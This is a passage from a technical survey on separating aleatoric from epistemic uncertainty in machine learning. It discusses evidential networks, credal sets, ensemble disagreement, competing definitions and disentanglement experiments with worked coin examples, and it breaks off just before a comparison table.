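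The method needs training examples of unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that nobody has samples of every input a network might receive, and suggest using generated examples or another dataset instead. The network can learn to recognise inputs like those examples, but training does not guarantee that it will respond the same way to other unfamiliar inputs.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, dispensed with unfamiliar examples. Their network produces an amount of "evidence" $e_k\ge 0$ for each class, and they set

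$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty. The beliefs in all the classes and $u$ add up to 1, a rule from the theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer developed from Dempster's work. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, $S$ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

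In one demonstration, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees of rotation.

### What the evidence measures

If the evidence were a count of relevant observations, $u$ would be a sensible measure of ignorance. But the network doesn't count anything. It produces whatever numbers minimise its loss, which for one example is

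$$\sum_k\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The last term penalises evidence for classes other than the labelled one, and its weight $\lambda$ rises to 1 over the first ten rounds of training.

Consider what this loss does with two coins. If a coin has two heads, evidence for heads is never wrong, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows, and $u$ approaches 0. If the coin is fair, every toss contradicts the evidence for one side. With $\lambda=1$ and equal numbers of heads and tails, the loss is lowest when both parameters are about 1.12, so

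$$u\approx\frac{2}{2.24}\approx 0.89.$$

This value is the same after ten tosses as after a million. The network would report near-total ignorance of the coin's bias even when the data have established it, because the penalty reduces the evidence when labels are noisy.

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that the difficulty is general. Many methods average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. For a convex loss, such as squared error, predicting the distribution's mean gives an average loss no higher than drawing a probability from it at random. Putting all the weight on one probability therefore minimises the average loss, even after very few tosses. The second term in the formula above has this effect because it shrinks as $S$ grows.

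A penalty for departing from a uniform distribution prevents this collapse, but the size of the penalty then determines the answer. Take the logarithmic loss (with natural logarithms), let $f$ be the fraction of heads, and apply the penalty with weight $\lambda$ to every example. The best second-order distribution is

$$Q(\theta)\;\propto\;\theta^{f/\lambda}(1-\theta)^{(1-f)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and half the tosses heads, this is exactly the Bayesian posterior after 5 heads in 10. The learner would produce the same distribution after 500 heads in 1,000, because the formula does not include the number of tosses. The engineer therefore sets the effective sample size by choosing $\lambda$.

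In Bengs and colleagues' simulations of coin tosses, the uncertainty fell as the sample grew, which suggests that they applied the penalty once to the whole sample. The uncertainty still depended heavily on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. For a fair coin, the entropy was 6.53 bits both for 100 tosses with $\lambda=0.1$ and for 10,000 tosses with $\lambda=10$. By comparison, a uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.97 bits.

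These results left open whether some other loss could do better. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a loss that would be lowest on average when learners report their real beliefs. Suppose a learner has beliefs $Q$ about the probabilities but reports $\hat Q$. The expected loss is

$$\mathrm{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[\sum_y\theta_y\,L(\hat Q,y)\Big]=\sum_y\mathrm{E}_Q[\theta_y]\,L(\hat Q,y).$$

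The right-hand side depends on the learner's beliefs only through their average. That average is 1/2 for both the fair coin and the untossed coin, so a given report has the same expected loss for both coins. No loss of this kind can give a learner a reason to report a spike for one coin and a flat distribution for the other.

Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem: under certain conditions, every loss sometimes gives a dishonest report a lower expected loss than an honest one. This seems too strong for two classes. The squared error of the averaged prediction meets one set of their conditions, yet an honest report never has a higher expected loss than a dishonest one. But that loss uses only the average from the report, so it gives no incentive to describe the rest truthfully.

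The underlying problem is that a label records an outcome, not a probability. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a prior to represent its ignorance. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes an alternative that partly avoids the problem by training a single network to reproduce the probabilities an ensemble predicts. The network then has real examples of the distribution it is supposed to learn, but it also inherits the ensemble's blind spots.

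### Evidential regression and its defenders

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the evidential approach to numerical outcomes. Their network has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the outcome. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

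Amini and colleagues interpret $\nu$ as the number of imaginary observations behind the estimated mean, so the second formula resembles Fisher's squared standard error, which is the noise variance divided by the sample size.

On nine standard datasets, the method's average log-likelihood was the best or statistically tied for the best, compared with dropout and ensembles. A prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 for the other methods. The log-likelihood, however, scores the whole predictive distribution, and the same distribution can come from very different splits. That distribution depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so both rows below fit any dataset equally well:

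| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The loss also includes a penalty equal to the size of the error multiplied by $2\nu+\alpha$. Lowering $\nu$ and adjusting $\beta$ to match reduces the penalty without changing the fit. Fully minimising the loss would therefore drive $\nu$ towards zero and count all the uncertainty as epistemic, even if it were entirely noise. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports that Meinert and colleagues found such a degenerate optimum. This suggests that the method's successes come from training that stops before reaching it.

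In 2024, Juergens and colleagues retrained ordinary models on many fresh samples of the same size to measure how much the predictions varied. They compared this variation with the second-order distributions from evidential training, and the two generally did not match. They concluded that evidential uncertainty can at best be used to compare inputs, not to measure ignorance in absolute terms.

Defenders of evidential networks care more about how the networks behave than about whether their uncertainty represents a faithful belief. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls high uncertainty away from the training data an "intentional design choice" that follows from the Dirichlet prior and the penalty. This is a reasonable defence of evidential networks as warning systems, but it means that the designer partly sets the level of uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues'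 penalty also applies only to training examples, so its effect on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network extrapolates.

Evidential methods have had practical successes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) cites work by Soleimany and colleagues, who used evidential regression to train predictors of molecular properties with fewer examples and to guide a search for antibiotics. Both tasks only require ranking candidates. Researchers were still developing evidential classifiers in December 2025.

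### Distance from the training data

Another approach uses the training data rather than the models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe methods that estimate the density of the training inputs and treat low density at a new input as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. One version estimates a separate density for each class and predicts every class whose density at the new input is high enough. If no class qualifies, the learner lacks relevant examples. The uncertainty is mainly aleatoric when several classes qualify, because the classes overlap at that input.

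Density is hard to estimate for raw images, so DUQ and DDU use the features that a network computes just before its final output. DUQ gives each class a centre among these features and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest centre. DDU fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It treats low density under these distributions as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the network's ordinary prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. Both methods constrain the network so that clearly different images do not have the same features. Without this constraint, a network that was never trained on lorries could give a photograph of one the features of a familiar class, and the method would report low uncertainty.

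Density methods need only one network and can flag an unfamiliar input even if the members of an ensemble would agree on it. But density is only a rough guide to approximation uncertainty. If two equally dense regions each contain 100 measurements, with noise variances of 1 and 100, the standard errors of their averages are 0.1 and 1. Density methods also miss model uncertainty in well-sampled regions, where a straight line fitted to a curve can be badly wrong. Someone must also choose the density below which an input counts as unfamiliar.

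### Predicting the excess error

A method called DEUP, for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, aims at both gaps. Bengs and colleagues describe it as training a second model to predict how much worse the first model does than the best possible predictor. Jain and colleagues (2021) define epistemic uncertainty as this excess:

$$\text{epistemic}=\text{expected loss of the model}-\text{expected loss of the best possible predictor}.$$

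For the heart patient, the fitted model has an average squared-error loss of 0.2225, and the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.16. The excess, 0.0625, is the square of the gap between the true probability of 0.80 and the model's prediction of 0.55. With unlimited records, the excess would fall only to 0.01, whereas the disagreement in an ensemble of logistic regressions would fall to zero.

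The loss of the best possible predictor is hard to find. Repeated measurements of the same input can provide it, as with the fruit flies that Fisher analysed, but most datasets lack them. Without them, underestimating the noise makes the model's ignorance look larger than it is. The second model also has to learn from the first model's errors on held-out data, and its predictions may be unreliable for inputs unlike that data.

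### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. One way to build it is to start with many Bayesian priors and update each on the same data. For a coin, using all the priors that have the weight of one extra toss gives the same lower and upper probabilities of heads as Dempster's method. Priors with the weight of two tosses give a wider range, so the result still depends on a choice about prior knowledge.

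Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two ways to divide the uncertainty in such a set. Both use the highest entropy of any distribution in the set as the total. One counts the lowest entropy as aleatoric and the difference between the highest and lowest as epistemic. The other takes the epistemic part from the *generalised Hartley measure*, which for two classes is simply the width of the range of probabilities, and counts the rest as aleatoric. For the coins, in bits, the results are:

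| Evidence | Probability of heads | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Epistemic: difference | Epistemic: Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Like Senge and colleagues' method, both measures classify the uncertainty about an untossed coin as entirely epistemic. After ten tosses, the range is equally wide for both samples, but the difference in entropy is almost zero for the even split because entropy hardly changes near a probability of 1/2. An active learner that used this difference would therefore give low priority to tossing the evenly split coin again.

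A credal classifier can also predict several classes. It rejects a class if some other class is more probable under every distribution in its credal set. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, it would keep both heads and tails, and it would do the same for a coin known to be fair. As with Nguyen and colleagues' cautious classifier, the predicted set alone does not show whether it contains several classes because of noise or ignorance.

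Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build the set from the ensemble members whose relative likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. This requires no prior, and the set shrinks as data accumulate. For large networks, the threshold may exclude few members, because many networks can fit the training data almost perfectly and so have nearly the same likelihood. The width of the set then depends mostly on which networks the engineer trained.

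Manchingal's thesis instead uses a network that assigns belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones. Belief in "cat or dog" need not be divided between the two, and the undivided part determines the width of the credal set. Ten classes have 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so the network selects only a few, 20 in one experiment. Manchingal also adapted the method to the language model Llama 2 and to recognising weather conditions for autonomous racing. Credal sets were still used in 2026, for example in the work on classifying customer reviews.

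## Disputes over the definitions, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, researchers had many ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty but had not agreed on what the estimates should measure. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as a property of the posterior, with a less concentrated posterior meaning a more uncertain learner. But beliefs can be concentrated in more than one sense. For example, an untossed coin could have any bias, while the coin in the drawer has either two heads or two tails. This time the learner may toss either coin. The drawer coin has only two possible biases, 0 and 1, but they are as far apart as biases can be. The standard deviation of its bias is 0.5, compared with 0.29 for the untossed coin. The drawer coin therefore has fewer possible biases but a wider spread, so it isn't obvious which coin the learner knows less about.

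### What a measure of ignorance should satisfy

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tried to settle such questions by listing properties that any good measure should have. Four of them matter most here:

- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the learner is sure of the probabilities.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the learner's beliefs are uniform.
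- Both rise if the beliefs spread out around the same average. (A weaker version requires only that they do not fall.)
- Epistemic uncertainty stays the same if the beliefs move along the scale without changing shape.

Mutual information, the epistemic term in the entropy split, is 0.28 bits for the untossed coin, where beliefs are uniform, and 1 bit, the maximum, for the drawer coin. Wimmer and colleagues object that someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to two, as with the drawer coin, must know more than someone who knows nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

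Mutual information also changes when the range of believed probabilities shifts without changing width. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. It rises to 0.043 if the range moves to 0.45–0.85, and to 0.068 if it moves to 0–0.4. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for the range 0.45–0.85, which is too high, but they are right that the value rises.) *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to their criticism of entropy, and several later proposals use the variance of each class's probability instead. The variance is the same for all three ranges, but it is still higher for the drawer coin (0.25) than for the untossed coin (0.08).

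No other measure can fix that ranking without giving up one of the listed properties. Uniform beliefs become the drawer coin if each possible bias $\theta$ is replaced with a two-headed coin with probability $\theta$ and a two-tailed coin otherwise. This keeps the average bias the same and spreads the beliefs as far as possible. If spreading must raise epistemic uncertainty, the drawer coin has more of it than the untossed coin, so uniform beliefs cannot have the most. Under the weaker version of the spreading property, the two coins can at best tie. Mutual information also has the spreading property, although Wimmer and colleagues state that it does not. Spreading the biases around the same average lowers the average entropy of the possible coins and leaves total uncertainty unchanged, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, grows.

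The best defence of mutual information is that it measures something narrower, which is how much knowing the bias would help to predict the next toss. Knowing the bias would remove all the uncertainty about the next toss of the drawer coin, but only 28% on average for the untossed coin. To measure how much there is to learn about the coin itself, one can use the entropy of the beliefs about its bias. If the untossed coin could have any of 101 evenly spaced biases, that entropy is 6.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the drawer coin. A learner would know the drawer coin's bias after one toss, but would still have some doubt about the other coin's bias after hundreds.

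Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. They argue that before a coin has been tossed, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both run from 0 to 1, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even though the coin may be fair. The difference can therefore only be a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, as it is in Senge and colleagues' method. The entropy split avoids this problem only because its epistemic term starts well below the maximum.

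They then tested the entropy measures on images, using ensembles of ten networks and a *Laplace approximation*, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of a single trained network. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the training set grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. An estimate that starts high should fall if the outcomes are nearly certain, which weakens this evidence against the measures. For example, the estimate for an untossed coin starts at 0.72 bits and should fall if the coin turns out to have two heads. Handwritten digits are similar because they are rarely ambiguous.

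Their test with unfamiliar shapes is more worrying, because the share of uncertainty counted as epistemic depended heavily on the method. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all the extra uncertainty was counted as epistemic, while with the ensemble both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. Total uncertainty was also about five times higher with the Laplace approximation.

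### Schools that count different things

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) sorted the literature into schools of thought in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used a case equivalent to the drawer coin to show that three of the schools give incompatible answers:

| What counts as epistemic uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty about the drawer coin |
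|---|---|
| How many models still fit the data | Close to minimal |
| How much the remaining models disagree | Maximal |
| How far the input is from the training data | Depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen |

They assign Wimmer and colleagues to the school that counts models, and say that the listed properties imply a value close to zero for the drawer coin. However, the requirement about spreading implies the opposite. The schools do disagree, though, because the number of remaining models and a measure of how much they differ can move in opposite directions as data arrive.

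Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Some define it as the error of the best model in the chosen class, and others as the randomness in the outcome itself. For the heart patient described earlier, the best logistic regression has an expected squared error 0.01 higher than a perfect predictor's. That 0.01 is aleatoric under the first definition, because no amount of data removes it from a logistic regression, but epistemic under the second, because switching to a better model can. Many papers calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so the choice of definition changes both numbers.

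Whether a chatbot's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on time. Given only the conversation so far, its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible and so aleatoric, but because it could ask a follow-up question, the same uncertainty is also reducible and so epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had said much the same about engineers who could still take measurements. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms as rough labels but want researchers to state which source of uncertainty they mean and which task the estimate is for.

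### Omitted variables, wrong labels and missing records

Gruber and colleagues, who count everything that is not aleatoric as epistemic, showed how ordinary defects in data blur the line between the two.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a car journey from the distance alone. On dry days the journey averages 10 minutes with a variance of 1, and on wet days it averages 14 minutes with a variance of 25. If half the days are wet and the data do not include the weather, the law of total variance gives

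$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{journey}) = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(25)}_{13}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(10-12)^2+\tfrac12(14-12)^2}_{4} = 17.$$

All 17 is aleatoric for someone without weather records, but someone who could add them would attribute 4 of the 17 to not knowing the weather. The figure is also far too high for every dry day and too low for every wet one. A missing feature can therefore make an aleatoric estimate too low as well as too high.

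Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and annotators mislabel one case in ten, whether or not the patient is ill. The proportion labelled as ill is then

$$0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1 = 0.14.$$

With enough data, a perfectly flexible network will learn to predict 14%, even though it can represent the correct probability. The entropy of its prediction will be 0.58 bits instead of the correct 0.29, and more labels of the same quality will not correct this. Gruber and colleagues use such cases to argue against the view, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman share, that model uncertainty nearly disappears for very flexible networks.

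Missing records can have the same effect. If 20% of patients are ill, and 90% of the ill but only 45% of the healthy return for a follow-up visit, a third of the complete records belong to ill patients. A model trained on those records will predict a 33% chance of illness, not 20%. Gruber and colleagues use the term *data uncertainty* for doubt about how a dataset relates to the world. In their example, experts assigned job descriptions to official occupation codes. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, but pairs from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's labels would therefore learn some of that institute's unwritten rules.

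They also point out that the two kinds of uncertainty do not add up even in linear regression. If the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 0.75 for the error in the fitted line, the prediction's standard deviation is 1.25, not 1.75. But this objection applies only to the widths of intervals, because the variances do add up ($1+0.5625=1.25^2$).

Defenders of two categories can reply that the 5% is the target, so the gap between 5% and 14% is ignorance and therefore epistemic. This reply is consistent and follows from Gruber and colleagues' own definition, but Gruber and colleagues answer that "remaining uncertainty" is too vague to be of much use. All three problems would count as "epistemic", although better labels would fix the 14%, tracing the missing patients would fix the 33%, and weather records would improve the journey times. An ensemble would not detect the labelling problem,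 because with enough data all its members would agree on 14%.

### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision a prediction will inform. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part as how much new data would lower that loss.

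Let $h[p_n]$ be the uncertainty in a prediction after $n$ observations. Collecting $m$ more changes it by $h[p_n]-h[p_{n+m}]$. This depends on what the new data turn out to be, so they take the average over the data that a given collection policy $\pi$ would really produce. With unlimited data,

$$\underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_\pi\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{h[p_n]-\mathrm{E}_\pi\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

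The split therefore depends on the loss, the learning method and the way of collecting data. It also works for a learner with only one model, whereas the entropy split needs several. For an untossed coin, averaging over a uniform prior and assuming that the learner may toss it without limit, three decisions give three different splits:

| Decision | Total | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
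| Call heads or tails, with a cost of 1 for a wrong call | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name a number, with squared error | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| State probabilities, with logarithmic loss | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

More tosses would remove half the uncertainty for someone predicting heads or tails, but only 28% of it for someone stating probabilities. If the policy allows only tosses of a different coin, more tosses would remove none of the uncertainty in either case.

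The 0.28 in the last row is the mutual information. It matches the reducible part because the table averages over all the coins the prior allows. For a single coin, it is only an estimate of how much the entropy will eventually fall, and the estimate is accurate only if the coin's bias is close to 0.2 or 0.8.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. After eight heads in ten tosses, the learner expects heads with probability 3/4, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The estimated reduction in entropy, given by the mutual information, is 0.06 bits. If the coin is really fair, further tosses will eventually raise the entropy to 1 bit, so the true reduction is −0.19 bits. The error arises because the learner must simulate future tosses using its own beliefs, which are wrong about this coin.

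Bickford Smith and colleagues point to earlier experiments with small datasets in which mutual information was a very poor estimate of the eventual fall in entropy. It would have been more accurate to assume that unlimited data would remove all the uncertainty. Its success in active learning is therefore puzzling, since it beat total entropy there in the same kind of experiment. They suggest that an active learner needs to know only what the next few labels will reveal about the parameters. In their simulations, mutual information estimated this short-run gain more accurately than it estimated the long-run fall in entropy, though they do not claim that this holds in general.

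The theory proposed by Bickford Smith and colleagues makes clear what "reducible" means, but it has drawbacks. Uncertainty depends on the user's losses, so a weather forecast used by both farmers and pilots has no single amount of it. The true reduction in uncertainty depends on an unknown process and unlimited data, so nobody can calculate it in practice. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic amount of new data instead. The reduction can also be negative, which correctly describes an overconfident learner but fits poorly with the idea that reducible uncertainty is part of a total.

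### Data that never helps

Young argues that the field's usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual measure. The proof uses a problem with two kinds of input, $X=0$ and $X=1$, and a hidden switch $J$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the noisy version, with a noise level of 0.1, the probability that the label is 1 is:

| | $J=0$ | $J=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with $X=0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
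| Inputs with $X=1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All the training data have $X=0$, but the learner must predict a label at $X=1$. The training labels carry no information about the switch $J$, so the prediction stays at 1/2 however many of them the learner sees. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits would remain if the learner knew $J$ and 0.53 bits are mutual information. One label at $X=1$ lowers the mutual information to 0.21 bits on average, and a second lowers it to 0.12.

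The contradiction is clearest without noise, when the label at $X=1$ equals $J$. The measure then classifies the whole bit as epistemic. But if "epistemic" means "removable by more training data", none of the bit is epistemic, so all of it must be aleatoric. Yet anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label with certainty, so the bit isn't aleatoric either. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

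Young therefore proposes three categories. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains when $J$ is known, *sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data of the same kind, and *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The noisy example has 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, no sample-reducible uncertainty and 0.53 bits of mechanism-reducible uncertainty. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty does not show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

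The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include $X=1$. If even one example in 10,000 has $X=1$, unlimited data will eventually reveal the switch. But Young's bounds imply that 7,800 examples would still leave at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty on average, so for a learner with a limited budget, rare data can be almost as useless as missing data.

An obvious reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of looking up a Swahili word supports this reading, since a dictionary isn't another random sample. Young accepts that the reply removes the contradiction, but says that anyone who makes it concedes the main point, because reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues had already included this dependence in their definition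 through the collection policy.

Young adds that researchers act on the narrower meaning, whatever they say they believe. They test an estimator by checking that its estimates fall as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did, and then treat a high value as a reason to collect more of the same data. This criticism is fair for those practices but weaker for active learning. BALD would score an input with $X=1$ at 0.53 bits and an input with $X=0$ at zero, so it would immediately select an input with the useful label, if one were available.

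Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation $Z$ lowers the epistemic term. Averaging over the possible data, and writing $Y_\star$ for the label to be predicted, the reduction is

$$I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y_\star,D).$$

This difference can be negative. Suppose two fair coins lie covered on a table, $J$ is the side that coin A shows, and the learner must predict coin B. Knowing A would not help, so the epistemic term is zero and the one bit of uncertainty about B is all aleatoric. Then someone reveals that the coins match. Knowing A would now determine B, so the same bit is all epistemic. The formula gives $0-1=-1$, even though B is no harder to predict than before.

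The same caution applies to Young's claim that more training data can be "strictly harmful". In a simulation, the epistemic term rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32. The learner was estimating a curve, but $J$ was only which of two scales the curve had outside the range of the data, so ignorance about the curve itself was included in the aleatoric term. More data cannot raise the total entropy on average, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic term rose. If $J$ had included the curve, the epistemic term could not have risen.

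### What ensemble disagreement depends on

Young's other theorems show how disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can be much too low or much too high. It is too low when every network learns the same hedged prediction. Young trained eight small networks on many random versions of the two-input problem, each with its own hidden switch, and scored their predictions at $X=1$. Nothing the networks were given revealed the switch, so the best prediction was always 1/2. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.53.

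The networks agreed because training rewarded each of them for averaging over the switch. If each had instead used one value of $J$, with half predicting 0.1 and half 0.9, their disagreement would have been correct. This theorem applies to models trained on very many related problems, not to an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset. *Position* (2025), a paper on epistemic uncertainty estimation, describes a similar failure in Bayesian deep learning. It cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as networks get larger.

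When the networks in an ensemble train on the same dataset and have more weights than examples, their disagreement depends on their random starting weights. For example, suppose each network is a linear model with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, trained on one example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=3$. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because the example gives no information about it. At the new input $(0,1)$, each network predicts its starting value of $w_2$. The variance across the ensemble is 0.01 if the engineer drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 if the standard deviation was 10.

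Young proved the general version for linear models and tested it with 60 weights and 20 examples. The variance within ensembles of 256 models differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9%. The variance equalled the correct Bayesian variance only when the starting weights had the same spread as the prior.

That result is a weaker objection to ensembles than it sounds, because the Bayesian answer depends on the prior in exactly the same way. Someone who draws the starting weights from a prior they believe gets the correct variance in this example. But engineers usually choose starting weights to make training work, not to express a belief. Real ensembles are also nonlinear and often stop training early, so neither theorem describes them exactly.

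### A third category

Several researchers would add a third category for doubt about the model's assumptions. Malinin and Gales had already added one for the mismatch between training and test data. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, goes further and calls the third kind *frame* or *ontological* uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether an analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and class of models. Economists and policy analysts have called similar kinds of doubt "Knightian" and "deep" uncertainty.

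Fauriat, who discloses that a language model wrote the paper's prose, argues that error bars do not reflect whatever the analyst leaves out. The paper's example is Bertrand Russell's story of a bird that is fed every morning until its owner kills it. If the bird treats the mornings as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior, then after 364 feedings it gives the next one a probability of 0.997. Its total uncertainty is only 0.03 bits, so neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part is large enough to signal the danger. Fauriat thinks no formula can measure this kind of doubt, because any formula would need assumptions of its own, and instead recommends outside criticism, exploration and imagining in advance how a plan might fail.

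Haußmann and colleagues classify such doubts as epistemic and divide epistemic uncertainty into four kinds. A network's prediction may be wrong because of accidents of training or the particular sample, because the model class does not contain the truth, or because conditions have changed since training. All four are forms of ignorance, so the name fits. But Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods are calibrated only for data like the training data, and that their uncertainty estimates may not rise when conditions change. A reader told that epistemic uncertainty is low could easily assume that the estimate covers all four kinds.

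Fauriat's claim that analysts cannot check their assumptions from within their own analysis is too strong as a general rule. Fisher showed that a straight line was the wrong model for his fruit-fly data using only the data he was fitting. The turkey cannot make such a check, because its record of being fed for 364 days would be the same whether or not there was a plan to kill it.

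## Experiments on whether the two estimates separate, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can test whether a method's two estimates respond to different causes without agreeing on a definition of epistemic uncertainty. They can add noise to the labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate, or shrink the training set, which should raise only the epistemic one. They can also measure how strongly the two estimates correlate across inputs, and check whether each is useful for its intended task, such as predicting where human labellers disagree or recognising unfamiliar images.

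### Changing the noise and the amount of data

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared dropout, ensembles and two related methods on a noisy curve and on photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph. The choice of method changed both estimates, although the noise in the photographs was the same for every method. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori concluded that the two estimates interact and that ensembles separate them best, but they judged this mostly from plots and from five of the most ambiguous faces.

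One of their methods, Flipout, learns a normal distribution over each weight. It gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, even for faces it misclassified. They attributed this to a feature of Flipout that makes training less erratic, but they had also switched off the prior, which is a likelier cause. Without a prior to keep the weights spread out, training can settle on a single value for each weight. Bengs and colleagues proved the same collapse for second-order distributions.

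de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, turned the idea into a numerical test with two experiments. In one, they retrained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the other, they kept all the data and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. Error rates rise in both cases, from ignorance in the first and from noise in the second. An ideal epistemic estimate would follow the error rate only when the data shrink, and an ideal aleatoric estimate only when the labels get noisier.

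Their score averages the departures from this ideal. If $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the two estimates, and $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ and $\rho_{\text{size}}$ are correlations with the error rate in the two experiments, then

$$\mathrm{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_a)-1|+|\rho_{\text{size}}(u_e)-1|+|\rho_{\text{size}}(u_a)|+|\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_e)|\Big).$$

A method that separates the two uncertainties perfectly scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate scores 0.5 if the total follows the error rate perfectly, because the first two terms are then 0 and the last two are 1. Such a method would look perfect on the first two terms alone, and de Jong and colleagues complain that most earlier tests measured only those.

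The table gives averages over two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. It compares the entropy split with Kendall and Gal's noisy class scores:

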